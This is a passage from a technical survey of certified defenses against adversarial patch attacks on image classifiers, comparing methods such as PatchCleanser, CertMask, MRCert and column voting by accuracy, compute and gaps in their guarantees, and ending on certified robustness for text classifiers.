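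The proof uses the masked image in which the mask covers the patch, since this image is the same before and after the attack. If its label is correct, it disagrees with the attacker's wrong label and causes an alarm. If its label is wrong, its confidence is below τ, so it causes an alarm even if it matches the attacker's label.

PatchGuard++, an earlier detector, treats low confidence in the opposite way. It ignores masked predictions with confidence below the threshold, which avoids false alarms, and certifies an image only if every masked prediction is correct and has confidence above the threshold. The table compares both methods with the plain rule on ImageNet, using the same network and 32 by 32 patches.

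| | Certified accuracy | Right label and no alarm, clean images | False alarms among correctly classified images | Accuracy when no alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 82.0% | 0.7% | 82.7% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 77.9% | 5.6% | 84.7% |
| One-mask rule | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 91.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% | 94.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% | 97.5% |
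| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% | 98.6% |

At the same threshold, PatchGuard++ and HiCert have the same two values in the first two columns, but in swapped order. HiCert's certified accuracy is 82.0%, only half a point below the network's own accuracy, but it raises alarms on nearly half of the clean pictures that the network classifies correctly. A detector that raised an alarm on every picture would have a certified accuracy of 82.5%, so certified accuracy means little without the rate of false alarms.

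HiCert is still useful where a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm. At τ = 0.8, predictions without an alarm are right 97.5% of the time on clean pictures. HiCert also certifies about two thirds of the pictures that the network misclassifies, while the plain rule certifies none of them. The alarm sounds on these certified pictures whether or not they have been attacked.

Many of the extra certificates cover images that were vulnerable under the plain rule. When Zhou and colleagues attacked that rule with 32-pixel patches, they could produce a wrong label without an alarm for almost every ImageNet image that lacked a certificate. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, they succeeded for more than a quarter of such images.

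### CertMask and recovery from a single round

*CertMask* reports much higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser for recovery, although it uses only one mask at a time. With a ViT and 2% patches on ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 75.5%, a gain of 13.4 points, and its clean accuracy was 84.5%.

CertMask arranges the masks so that k of them cover the patch wherever it is. A mask of width M covers a patch of width p if the patch's centre falls within a central zone M − p pixels wide. To cover each position once, the defender places the masks so that these zones tile the image. To cover each position k times, the defender can repeat the tiling k times or add shifted copies of it, with masks wrapping around the edges. The main experiments use shifted copies and k = 6.

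The defender then labels every masked image. If all the labels agree, the defender returns that label. If one label appears exactly k times, the defender returns it, assuming that it comes from the k masks that cover the patch. Otherwise, the defender returns the most common label.

CertMask's four theorems concern only how many masks the defender needs to cover the patch. They don't prove that the last step returns the right label, and an attacker who controls the other predictions can make it return the wrong one. If the attacker leaves one of those predictions correct and changes the rest to "dog", the right label appears k + 1 times, no label appears exactly k times, and the defender returns "dog".

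Correct predictions under every single mask are not enough to certify a picture, whatever rule combines the predictions. Two clean pictures, labelled "cat" and "dog", might differ only in two patch-sized regions too far apart for one mask to cover both, and the classifier might label each picture correctly under every single mask. Copying one of the two regions from the dog picture into the cat picture produces an image that is one patch away from both originals. A defense that certified both would have to return "cat" and "dog" for that image. PatchCleanser's test can't certify both, because the two pictures become identical when two masks hide both regions, and the classifier then gives them the same label.

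Correct predictions under every single mask guarantee detection, and CertMask's 75.5% is close to the figures for detectors. Until someone proves that CertMask recovers the right label, its results are more comparable with those figures than with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. CertMask's narrower masks probably also contribute to the gain, since they were 48 pixels wide for 2% patches and PatchCleanser's were 64. The CertMask paper attributes part of the gain to PatchCleanser's masks being random, but they form a fixed grid.

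The saving in computation is also doubtful. The number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks n for CertMask and to n² for PatchCleanser, but CertMask uses many more masks. By its formula, six-fold coverage with 48-pixel masks requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks on ImageNet. PatchCleanser needs 666 predictions for a certificate and often only 36 for a label.

### Certifying an image that already contains a patch

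PatchCleanser can't certify an incoming image if a patch has already changed its predicted label, because the true label is unknown and masking the patch produces a different label from the unmasked image. *MRCert* (Zhou et al.) solves this problem by applying up to four masks at a time. As a recovery defense, it uses disagreement between the masked predictions to infer how many patches an image contains, not to raise an alarm.

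The defender first tries every pair of masks. If no pair changes the label predicted for the unmasked image, the defender returns that label. Otherwise, the image probably contains a patch, and the defender searches for one mask after which adding any two more does not change the label. If no such mask exists, the defender assumes there are two patches and searches for a pair of masks with the same property.

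The certificate requires one more mask because, if the incoming image already contains one patch, its certificate must also cover images with two. A label predicted without masks is certified if it stays the same under every set of three masks, and a label recovered with one mask is certified if it stays the same under any three further masks.

If a clean image is labeled correctly under every set of four masks, any version of it with one patch will receive both the right label and a certificate. This is the strongest guarantee, and MRCert gave it for 38.7% of ImageNet images against 16-pixel patches and 15.6% against 32-pixel patches, 8.2 and 3.5 points more than the voting defense. MRCert's clean accuracy was 81.3%, about 10 points higher than the voting defense's.

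The additional masks lower the ordinary certified accuracy, which was 39.5% for 32-pixel patches, about 14 points below PatchCURE's. They also multiply the number of predictions, since a set of 36 masks would give 66,711 combinations of up to four. MRCert certified the entire ImageNet validation set in 34 hours on one graphics card, about 2.4 seconds per image, so it probably used far fewer masks.

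Zhou and colleagues also placed real adversarial patches on 500 ImageNet pictures. Among the pictures whose label a 16-pixel patch had changed, MRCert recovered and certified the right label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE certified none. When certificates were not required, PatchCURE returned the right label for 67.6% of all the patched pictures, against 62.4% for MRCert. With 32-pixel patches, the gap was wider, at 62.2% against 49.0%.

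## Accuracy and compute at ImageNet scale

The first column-voting defense certified about 14% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, and PatchCleanser certified 62% a year later. Better networks and training account for part of that gain. The defenses also differ greatly in how much computation they need.

The table lists recovery defenses against one square 2% patch. Most figures come from each defense's own paper, with three exceptions. The PatchGuard team measured Clipped BagNet, and BagCert's designers gave their figures to Xiang and colleagues for the PatchCleanser comparison. The figures for MSGreedyCutout, a 2023 method for training PatchCleanser's classifier, come from *CertMask*. Only one result in the table is current, and the rest are historical because they predate 2025.

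| Defense | Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Passes to label a clean picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 2020 | BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 1 |
| Column vote | 2020 | ResNet-50 | 44.6% | 13.9% | 299 |
| PatchGuard | 2020 | BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 1 |
| BagCert | 2021 | Modified BagNet | 45.3% | 22.7% | 1 |
| Column vote | 2021 | ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 224 |
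| Column vote | 2021 | ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 224 |
| Column vote, stride 10 | 2021 | ViT-B | 68.3% | 36.9% | 23 |
| PatchCleanser | 2021 | ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 53.0% | 36 or more |
| PatchCleanser | 2021 | ViT-B | 83.9% | 62.1% | 36 or more |
| ECViT | 2022 | ViT-B | 78.6% | 41.7% | 37 |
| ViP | 2022 | ViT-B | 75.8% | 40.4% | 224 |
| PatchCURE, fast | 2023 | ViT-B | 76.3% | 47.1% | about 1 |
| PatchCURE, slow | 2023 | ViT-B | 82.5% | 61.6% | 36 or more |
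| MSGreedyCutout | 2023 | ViT | 82.4% | 64.9% | – |
| CertMask | 2025 (current) | ViT-B | 84.5% | 75.5%, recovery not proved | 1,176 |

CertMask has the highest figure but no proof of recovery, and one of its own experiments suggests that the figure measures something weaker. Against 3% patches, it certified 78.6% of pictures both with a set of masks that covered every patch position once and with the same masks repeated six times. One would expect the two results to match if a picture counts as certified whenever it meets the condition for certified detection.

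MSGreedyCutout's 64.9%, an older result, is therefore still the best certified recovery among the defenses in the table. MRCert, the 2026 defense for images that already contain a patch, had an ordinary certified accuracy of only 39.5%.

### Predicting and certifying

A defender who uses one of these classifiers has to compute a prediction for every picture, but computes the certificates behind a published accuracy figure only once, on a labelled test set. The next table lists the number of passes through the network that each requires.

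| Defense | To label one picture | To certify one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel ablation | 100 or more, with fewer abstentions as the number grows | about 11,000 |
| All columns | 224 | the same 224 |
| Every tenth column | 23 | the same 23 |
| Small receptive fields | 1 | the same 1 |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 36 if all agree, at most 666 | 666 |
| CertMask, 2% patches | 1,176 | 1,176, for detection |

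Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by random ablation would require 550 million forward passes. That would take about three weeks on one graphics card at the speed Xiang and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 in the PatchCURE tests, which helps explain why Levine and Feizi used only 400 images. PatchCleanser would need at most 33 million passes, or about two days with a ViT-B on the same card. It would finish sooner in practice because the defender can stop checking an image at the first wrong prediction.

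Xiang and colleagues estimate that PatchCleanser needs 1,205 billion arithmetic operations to label an image with a ViT-B, about 68 times the 17.6 billion needed for a single pass. On average, then, the second round takes nearly as much computation as the first.

These estimates are for clean images. A patch that produces different labels under many different masks could raise the number of passes towards 666, so an attacker who can't change the label may still be able to slow the system down. Column voting takes the same time on every image.

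The defender can also use fewer masks. With four, certifying a picture takes only 10 predictions, but each mask has to be 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the picture. This appears to be the fastest setting in the PatchCleanser paper, where Xiang and colleagues measured 78.8 milliseconds per picture and 44.3% certified accuracy. Their normal setting of 36 masks took 672.4 milliseconds per picture and certified 62.2% of the same 5,000 test pictures.

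### Measured speeds

Salman and colleagues timed batches of 1,024 images on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, excluding loading time. Certified accuracy is again for patches covering 2% of the image.

| | Certified accuracy | Seconds for 1,024 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defense | – | 0.67 |
| ViT-B, no defense | – | 0.95 |
| PatchGuard | 26.0% | 3.05 |
| ViT-B, 19-pixel columns, stride 10 | 36.9% | 3.2 |
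| ViT-B, 37-pixel columns, stride 10 | 36.1% | 5.9 |
| ViT-B, all 19-pixel columns | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50, all 19-pixel columns | 18.3% | 149.5 |

With a stride of 10, the column vote is about as fast as PatchGuard and certifies 11 percentage points more images. The 37-pixel version takes almost twice as long as the 19-pixel one and certifies slightly fewer images, but its clean accuracy is 72.6%, compared with 68.3%.

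For PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues ran many more defenses on an RTX A4000 workstation card, in batches of four, with loading time included. They wrote their own versions of ECViT, ViP and BagCert for the speed tests because the original code was not public, and copied the accuracy figures from the papers.

| | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, no defense | – | 191.7 |
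| PatchCURE, fast | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| BagCert | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| PatchGuard | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| Column vote, ViT-B, stride 10 | 33.0% | 20.5 |
| PatchCleanser, fewer masks | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| ECViT | 41.7% | 2.25 |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| Column vote, ResNet-50 | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| Column vote, ViT-B, 37-pixel columns | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| ViP | 40.4% | 0.8 |

The numbers in the two tables aren't directly comparable. On the A4000, PatchCURE is almost nine times as fast as the column vote with a stride of 10, even though the vote's speed on the A100, about 325 images per second, is higher than the 182 listed for PatchCURE.

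The A4000 results also seem to understate the speed of column voting. The full vote with 37-pixel columns took 240 times as long as a plain ViT-B, whereas Salman and colleagues found a factor of 62 on their own card. The operation counts in the PatchCURE paper imply a factor of only 52, so the re-run probably gained little from dropping empty tokens. At a factor of 62, the vote would label about three images per second on the A4000, slightly more than PatchCleanser. The ViP version in these tests took as many operations as 224 passes over whole images, so it could probably run faster too.

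The accuracy figures also differ, though by less. The column vote with a stride of 10 certified 33.0% of images in the re-run, against 36.9% in the original paper, and its clean accuracy was a percentage point lower. Xiang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### The price of PatchCURE's speed

PatchCURE is a family of defenses whose certified accuracy depends heavily on the settings. The designer chooses which groups of tokens can attend to one another in the early layers, and after which layer to apply the masks. Masking the input directly is slowest and is equivalent to PatchCleanser. Masking after the last of the 12 attention layers is fastest, because only a very small classifier must rerun for each mask. The table compares these two extremes for three kinds of token group.

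| Token groups | Masks on the input: clean / certified | Pictures per second | Masks after the last layer: clean / certified | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-height bands, 32 pixels wide | 82.2% / 47.8% | 19.7 | 78.3% / 44.2% | 189.9 |
| Full-height bands, 16 pixels wide | 82.5% / 53.8% | 8.3 | 76.3% / 47.1% | 182.0 |
| Blocks, 32 by 32 pixels | 82.5% / 61.6% | 2.0 | 71.3% / 46.8% | 158.1 |

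The masks have to cover whole groups. A 32-pixel patch can touch two of the seven wide bands, so each mask hides 29% of the picture and there are six mask positions. With narrow bands, the patch can touch three of 14, which gives 12 positions and masks that hide 21%. Blocks need 36 positions, but each mask hides only 8%. The slow version with blocks therefore takes about ten times as long as the one with wide bands because it has more positions, but it certifies far more pictures because each mask hides less.

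Moving the masks to the end lowers certified accuracy by 3.6 points with wide bands and 14.8 points with blocks. Tokens in a band can exchange information over the full height of the image, but tokens in a block can do so only within a small square. The fast versions are therefore within 3 points of one another. With wide bands, most of the gap to PatchCleanser comes from the large masks, while with blocks, most of it comes from the restricted attention.

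A defender can also choose an intermediate setting. With wide bands and masks after the ninth layer, PatchCURE labelled 58.4 images per second, with 80.0% clean accuracy and 46.7% certified accuracy. A larger transformer, ViT-L, masked after its last layer, had nearly the same speed and accuracy but used more than twice as much memory.

### What distorts the ranking

The accuracy of the undefended network varies between papers, even when they use the same architecture. ResNet-50 had 76.1% accuracy in Salman and colleagues' experiments, 80.1% in the PatchCURE tests and 82.3% in the PatchCleanser paper. The PatchCleanser version was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of labelled images.

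The extra pretraining data seems to have had little effect on certified accuracy. PatchCleanser using a ViT-B certified 62.1% with the extra data and 61.1% in the PatchCURE re-run without it. The figures for a ResNet-50 were 53.0% and 53.1%. Clean accuracy fell in the re-run by 1.4 points for the ViT-B and 3.3 for the ResNet-50. Other parts of the training also changed between the two papers, so the comparison is not controlled, but pretraining data is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points.

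Training mattered much more for the ResNet-50 column vote, whose certified accuracy rose from about 14% to about 27% when Salman and colleagues changed the training. A comparison that uses the original 14% therefore reports only about half the certified accuracy that column voting can reach with the same kind of network. The later table in the PatchCURE paper still lists 14.0%.

A result on 400 test images is uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction, one on 5,000 by about 1.3, and one on all 50,000 by about 0.4. ECViT, ViP and the ViT-B column vote differ by only a few points, so training choices could easily change their order even when sampling error is negligible.

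Some of the certified accuracies also depend on tuning the defense for exactly a 2% patch. If PatchGuard's mask must also cover 3% patches, its certified accuracy against 2% patches falls from 26.0% to 19.7%, barely above the ResNet-50 column vote, which stays at 18.3%. PatchCleanser would still certify at least 59.0%, its result for 3% patches.

### How much of masking's lead comes from the network

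The ResNet-50 column vote and PatchCleanser with a ViT-B differ in both method and network. Results for both methods on both networks, with the ResNet-50 column vote at its best training width, can separate the effects of these two changes.

| Certified accuracy, 2% patch | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Column vote | about 27% | 40.4% |
| PatchCleanser | 53.1% | 61.1% |

The ViT-B comparison is better than the ResNet-50 one because both of its results use networks pretrained as masked autoencoders on ImageNet alone, with 83.7% accuracy on whole images. Masking has 6.7 points more clean accuracy than voting and 20.7 points more certified accuracy. The ResNet-50 comparison gives a gap of about 26 points, but the network used for masking was 4 points more accurate without a defense.

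The difference between 27% and 61.1% is about 34 points. Changing the method accounts for 21 to 26 of those points, depending on which network is held fixed, and changing the network accounts for the other 8 to 13. Roughly two thirds of the gain therefore comes from masking. This estimate is rough because the training also differed, as each method requires. The column networks were trained on columns, and the masking networks on pictures with random parts hidden.

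PatchCleanser's results with ResMLP, a network without convolutions or attention, support this conclusion. Without a defense, ResMLP had 80.2% accuracy, lower than any ViT-B in these comparisons. PatchCleanser still certified 53.8% of images with ResMLP, 12 percentage points more than ECViT did with a ViT-B.

Two rounds of masking also certify more images than PatchGuard's single mask when both use the same network with a small receptive field. Xiang and colleagues compared them on six such networks, three based on ViT-B and three on BagNet, and double masking certified 14 to 21 percentage points more on all six. On the narrow-band transformer, it certified 47.1% of images and PatchGuard certified 29.9%, at nearly the same speed.

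A likely reason is that PatchGuard's certificate removes two regions of evidence from the correct class but only one from a competing class, whereas double masking removes the same two regions from every class.

Narrow-band PatchCURE is also close to ECViT in design, since both limit attention to vertical bands of a ViT-B. ECViT takes a vote over the bands and certifies 41.7%, while PatchCURE masks bands out and certifies 47.1%. This 5.4-point gap is much smaller than the 20.7-point gap between PatchCleanser and ViP. Most of masking's lead therefore seems to depend on letting the network use nearly the whole picture at once, which also makes PatchCleanser slow.

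## When the attack differs from the one certified

A patch certificate holds for a stated size, shape and number of patches. Published results mostly assume a single upright square, but an attacker can cut a sticker into a strip or use two stickers. For voting defenses, the number of votes the new attack can affect is enough to work out how much of the guarantee still holds.

### Flat patches and pairs of patches

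On a 224 by 224 image with 19-pixel columns, a patch w pixels wide touches w + 18 columns. A 32 by 32 patch touches 50, so the winning label must lead by more than 100 votes. If the attacker instead uses a rectangle of the same area, 64 pixels wide and 16 high, it touches 82 columns and the lead must exceed 164. A strip across the full width touches all 224 columns, however thin it is, so no certificate is possible.

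The guarantee ends well before that point. Even a unanimous vote can't certify against a patch wider than 93 pixels. This rules out certification against a horizontal line 94 pixels long and one pixel high, although it covers less than 0.2% of the image. Height doesn't affect the guarantee, so a unanimous vote does certify against a patch 93 pixels wide and as tall as the image, which covers 41% of it. Rotation can weaken the guarantee by making a patch wider. A 32-pixel square turned by 45 degrees is about 46 pixels wide and touches about 64 columns.

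The table gives the share of ablations that each attack can touch. A voting certificate is possible only when this share is below 50%, and the required lead is twice the share. The last column is for a single vote over all 224 columns and all 224 rows.

| Attack | 19-pixel columns | 19-pixel rows | 75-pixel blocks | Columns and rows together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 square | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
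| 64 wide, 16 high | 37% | 15% | 25% | 26% |
| 224 wide, 4 high | 100% | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Two 32 × 32 squares | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Row smoothing works well against flat patches, but an attacker who knows the defense can use a vertical strip instead. Block smoothing is the safest choice when the patch shape is unknown, though it certifies fewer images against square patches and needs many more forward passes. Adding the row votes to the column votes helps against moderately flat patches but still fails against a full-width strip. Taking a majority vote of three separate classifiers, as MajorCert does, would work better against that strip. The strip could change the column classifier's prediction, but the row and block classifiers would outvote it if each had a certificate for that shape.

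The hit counts of two patches add if at least 18 pixels separate them horizontally. If one patch is directly above the other, they touch the same 50 columns, so the second adds nothing to the count. In the worst case, two 32-pixel patches touch 100 columns, and the winning class must lead by more than 200 of the 224 votes. Three patches can touch 150 columns, which is too many for any certificate. Scattered pixels are worse because each one touches 19 columns. Six well-spaced pixels touch 114, so column voting can never certify against more than five arbitrary pixels, while random ablation could certify against up to 34.

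A clean image needs the same lead, more than 200, to stay certified after an attack with one patch. Zhou and colleagues' voting defense gave that guarantee for 12.1% of ImageNet images, so those images are also certified against two 32-pixel patches, compared with 41.2% for one. Neither this defense nor PatchCURE certified any image against two patches of 48 pixels or more. Column ablation cannot do so because two such patches can touch 132 of the 224 columns, which is more than half.

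### What masking defenses need to know

PatchCleanser's proof requires at least one mask that hides the whole attack, so the defender must know how many patches to expect and upper limits on their width and height. Its usual 64 by 64 pixel masks are designed for 32 by 32 patches. A mask covers a 64 by 16 rectangle only if the rectangle starts exactly where the mask does, so the guarantee doesn't hold for patches of that shape.

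If the defender knows the attack's shape in advance, the masks can be fitted to it without hiding much more of the picture. By PatchCleanser's formula, 36 masks of 90 by 50 pixels cover every 64 by 16 rectangle, and each hides 9.0% of the picture instead of 8.2%. Masking can also give a certificate against a full-width strip 4 pixels high, an attack that makes column voting useless. For that strip, 36 horizontal bands 10 pixels high are enough, and each hides only 4.5% of the picture.

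A defender who doesn't know the patch's shape can combine several sets of masks. Covering squares, flat rectangles and upright rectangles would take 108 masks, and certifying an image would take 5,886 predictions instead of 666. Every prediction would have to be correct, so certified accuracy could not rise and might fall.

A second patch reduces certified accuracy more. The defender then needs correct predictions under every set of four masks, the same condition as MRCert's strongest guarantee. That condition held for 15.6% of ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE's ordinary one-patch certificate. Masking's lead over voting also shrinks, from about 12 points against one patch to 3.5 against two.

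### Patches larger than expected

Salman and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of column voting on ImageNet with that of three versions of PatchGuard, each with a mask made for one patch size.

| | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column vote, ViT-B | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| Column vote, original ResNet-50 | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard, mask for 1% | 32.3% | 0% | 0% |
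| PatchGuard, mask for 2% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| PatchGuard, mask for 3% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |

Each extra pixel of patch width adds one column to the hit count and two votes to the required lead, so column voting loses certification for a few images at a time. Levine and Feizi found the same gradual decline on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy was still high for 9 by 9 patches. PatchGuard's 0% results mean that its proof no longer covers any image once the patch is larger than the mask, not that every attack succeeds.

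PatchCleanser has the same kind of cutoff, but its coverage shrinks gradually as patches grow past it. With the usual masks, a 33-pixel patch escapes full coverage at only about 4% of its possible positions, and even there one mask hides all but a line or two of its pixels. The certificate no longer holds, because the attacker can choose one of these positions. In practice the classifier may well ignore such a thin strip, whereas in PatchGuard a single uncovered output can have an unlimited score.

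### Small changes to every pixel

A column certificate gives no protection against an attacker who changes the whole image slightly, because every column then contains altered pixels. Levine and Feizi worried that their defense might be unusually weak here, since the attacker can influence all the votes at once. They attacked the best column classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 50 gradient steps of half a brightness level each. Its accuracy was lower than that of an undefended ResNet-18 under the same attack, but not dramatically lower.

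Part of the difference may come from the column classifier's lower clean accuracy. But ordinary networks are easy to fool in this way, and the column classifier does slightly worse than they do, so it provides no defense against this kind of attack. Defending against both kinds requires a second method for the second kind.

The limit can also matter for real stickers, which can change pixels outside the patch by casting a shadow or reflecting light onto their surroundings. A defender could allow for this by assuming a larger patch, as long as the changes stay close to the sticker.

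### Certifying an image that may already be attacked

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images, but an operator using the classifier wants to know whether to trust its label for a particular image, which may already contain a patch.

The proof then has to work backward from the received image to the clean one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) calls this certifying over the inverse set, which contains every clean image the attacker could have turned into the received one. If the attacker can only insert words into a text, the inverse set consists of versions of the received text with words deleted. For patches, the two directions are the same because restoring the original pixels also changes only pixels inside one patch, so an ordinary certificate on the received image also covers the clean one.

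A defense's certification rate can differ greatly between clean and attacked images. PatchCURE certifies 53.4% of clean ImageNet images against 32-pixel patches, but it certified none of the 500 images that Zhou and colleagues attacked with such patches. It still labelled most of them correctly, and its guarantee remained true, but an operator could not have known which labels the guarantee covered. MRCert labelled fewer of these images correctly but certified 24.8% of them.

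Zhou and colleagues point out that defenses with low clean accuracy certify wrong labels more often. Their voting defense mislabels 28.6% of clean images and MRCert mislabels 18.7%, and some of these wrong labels will be certified.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They write mainly about certificates for small changes spread over the whole input, but most of their argument also applies to patches.

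Their central claim is that a certificate doesn't show whether an input has been attacked. It gives a distance to the nearest input with a different label, and both clean and attacked inputs can have a certificate. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input and so certifies every input, much as Levine and Feizi's classifier seems to have done with the smallest blocks on MNIST.

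If an attack stays within the certified limits, the operator doesn't need to know whether it happened, because the label would have been the same without it. Cullen and colleagues concede that the prediction stays constant against an attacker known to be bounded, but add that the prediction may still be incorrect. The disagreement is then mostly about whether real attackers stay within the bound.

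When the attack differs from the one certified, the attacker's label can receive a certificate. Suppose all 224 columns vote correctly and the attacker adds a strip 145 pixels wide. The strip touches 163 columns, so in the worst case the wrong label wins by 163 to 61. This lead of 102 is enough to certify the wrong label against 32-pixel patches.

A certificate against one patch still gives some protection against two. If a clean image is certified, an attacker can't turn it into a certified image with a different label by adding two patches of the permitted size. Both certificates would cover the image with only the first patch, and that image can't have two labels. An uncertified clean image has no such protection.

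Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers by showing them where successful attacks can't be, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. The proof for patches still holds, because it already assumes that the attacker knows everything about the defense. But many real attackers know less, and a list of column votes would show them where the lead is easiest to overturn. Keeping the votes private is a sensible precaution that has almost no downside.

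They also complain that users can't tell what a certified distance means in practice. Patch sizes are easier to interpret. If a road sign 60 centimetres wide fills a 224-pixel-wide image, a 32-pixel-wide patch corresponds to a sticker about 8.6 centimetres wide. In a wider scene, the sticker and the sign both cover fewer pixels.

Cullen and colleagues' broader accusation is that words like "guarantee" may produce "more security theater than actual security", because users will neglect other protections. They accept, up to a point, the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement. Their evidence that users will become complacent is thin, since it rests on a comparison with privacy guarantees and not on cases where a certificate led somebody to drop another safeguard. Levine and Feizi had given a similar warning in 2020, writing that provable guarantees might make users overconfident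 and that robustness is not correctness. The charge seems fair against a vendor who advertises a "certified" classifier without naming the patch size, but much weaker against a paper that states its limits.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose giving up part of the guarantee to gain speed. They start from randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise, which takes about 2,000 passes per image, and point out that most of this work is wasted because most inputs to a real system are clean.

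ProxC replaces the full certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the image exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and picks the lowest value at which images that fail the certificate rarely pass the quick test, with an extra margin for the effect of an attack. On average, at most 5% of future inputs will then pass the quick test even though an attack has changed their label.

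The table shows ResNet-50 results on ImageNet for small changes to the whole image (a Euclidean distance of 0.14). In the fallback version, the defender runs the full certificate whenever the quicker test rejects an image.

| | Share of images approved | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test with fallback | 72.4% | 829 |

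Choosing the label takes 50 of the 51 passes. The fallback version also accepts some images that the full certificate would reject, so it accepts more overall. At a distance of 0.5, the test that needs less compute accepted 29.0% of images on its own, compared with 54.7% for the full certificate.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested image noise and text edits, not patches, and the single-sample version doesn't transfer well to ablation. The extra margin must cover any effect an attack can have on the test. A 32-pixel patch can touch 22% of columns, so a test based on one random column could need a margin of 22 percentage points, which is more than a 5% tolerance allows. With 1,000 random pixels of an ImageNet picture, the same calculation allows for two attacked pixels. Column voting also has less to gain, since its votes provide the certificate without extra computation. PatchCleanser, which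 makes 666 predictions per certificate, would benefit more, but it would need a different kind of fast test.

An average guarantee is also poorly suited to an attacker who chooses the target. If stop signs make up 2% of the images, the test could wrongly approve every attacked stop sign and still meet the 5% limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed the limit for rare classes, and suggest uses such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should get the full certificate. In the second use, a system that must withstand targeted patches would still have to run the full certificate on the most important images.

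## Text, programs and prompts

Ablation certificates for images assume that every pixel keeps its position. In a text or program, an attacker can also insert or delete items, which shifts everything after them. Suppose "I like the film" becomes "Honestly, I like the film". An ablation that keeps the second and fourth words leaves "like" and "film" before the change, but "I" and "the" after it. Every position now holds a different word, although the attacker added only one. Ablating by fixed position therefore works for text only if the attacker replaces words without changing how many there are.

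### Masking random words

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied random ablation to this simpler case. Their method, RanMASK, replaces a fixed share of the words with a mask symbol, has a language model label each masked copy, and takes a vote. The base classifier is RoBERTa, which was pretrained to fill in masked words and so works well on masked text. The certificate covers any replacement of up to a given number of words, including misspellings. Earlier text certificates covered only swaps from a synonym list that the defender had to know in advance.

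The hit probability Δ has the same formula as for pixels, and Levine and Feizi assumed that the winning label could lose that whole share of the votes. Zeng and colleagues point out that it can lose only votes that it had. Let β be the label's share among the copies that show at least one of the changed words. The loss is then at most βΔ, and the prediction is safe if

p_c(x) − βΔ > 0.5.

This inequality is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimated β for randomly chosen words, found that it was almost equal to p_c(x), and used p_c(x) instead. A real attacker would choose the words with the highest β.

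Suppose a ten-word review contains one strongly positive word, "love", and each copy shows four words. "Love" is visible in 40% of the copies, and the classifier labels all of these positive. It also labels 80% of the other copies positive, so 88% of all copies are labeled positive. With β = 0.88, the left side of the condition is 0.88 − 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.528, so RanMASK certifies the review against one changed word. But the true β for "love" is 1. An attacker who replaces "love" with a strongly negative word could change the vote of every copy that shows it, reducing the positive share to 48%.

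RanMASK's published radii are therefore estimates, not proofs. Setting β to 1 would make them valid but smaller. For a 44-word news item with four words visible, a certificate against five changed words would require a vote share of 89.4% instead of 82.5%.

The table gives clean accuracy and the median radius in words, measured on 1,000 test texts per dataset. AG News contains news items sorted by topic, and SST2 contains film review sentences labelled positive or negative.

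| Words masked | AG News, accuracy | AG News, radius | SST2, accuracy | SST2, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | – | – |

Almost any handful of words from a football report suggests sport, but whether a review is positive may depend on a single word. With 90% of the words masked, the SST2 sentiment classifier does no better than guessing.

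For sentiment, even a valid certificate can be undesirable. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, point out that "likes", "loves" and "hates" are all one word apart. If a classifier's label for a sentence with "likes" is certified against any one-word change, the classifier gives the same label to the versions with "loves" and "hates", and at least one of those labels must be wrong.

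RanMASK also did well against actual attacks, though part of the gain may be misleading. TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, reduced an undefended RoBERTa to 15.8% accuracy on AG News, while RanMASK kept 55.1% when it counted votes and 42.7% when it averaged the network's scores. Zeng and colleagues explain that vote counts can mislead attacks that choose each change by its effect on the score. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) found that RanMASK resisted attacks but lost more clean accuracy than other defenses.

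### Deleting random items

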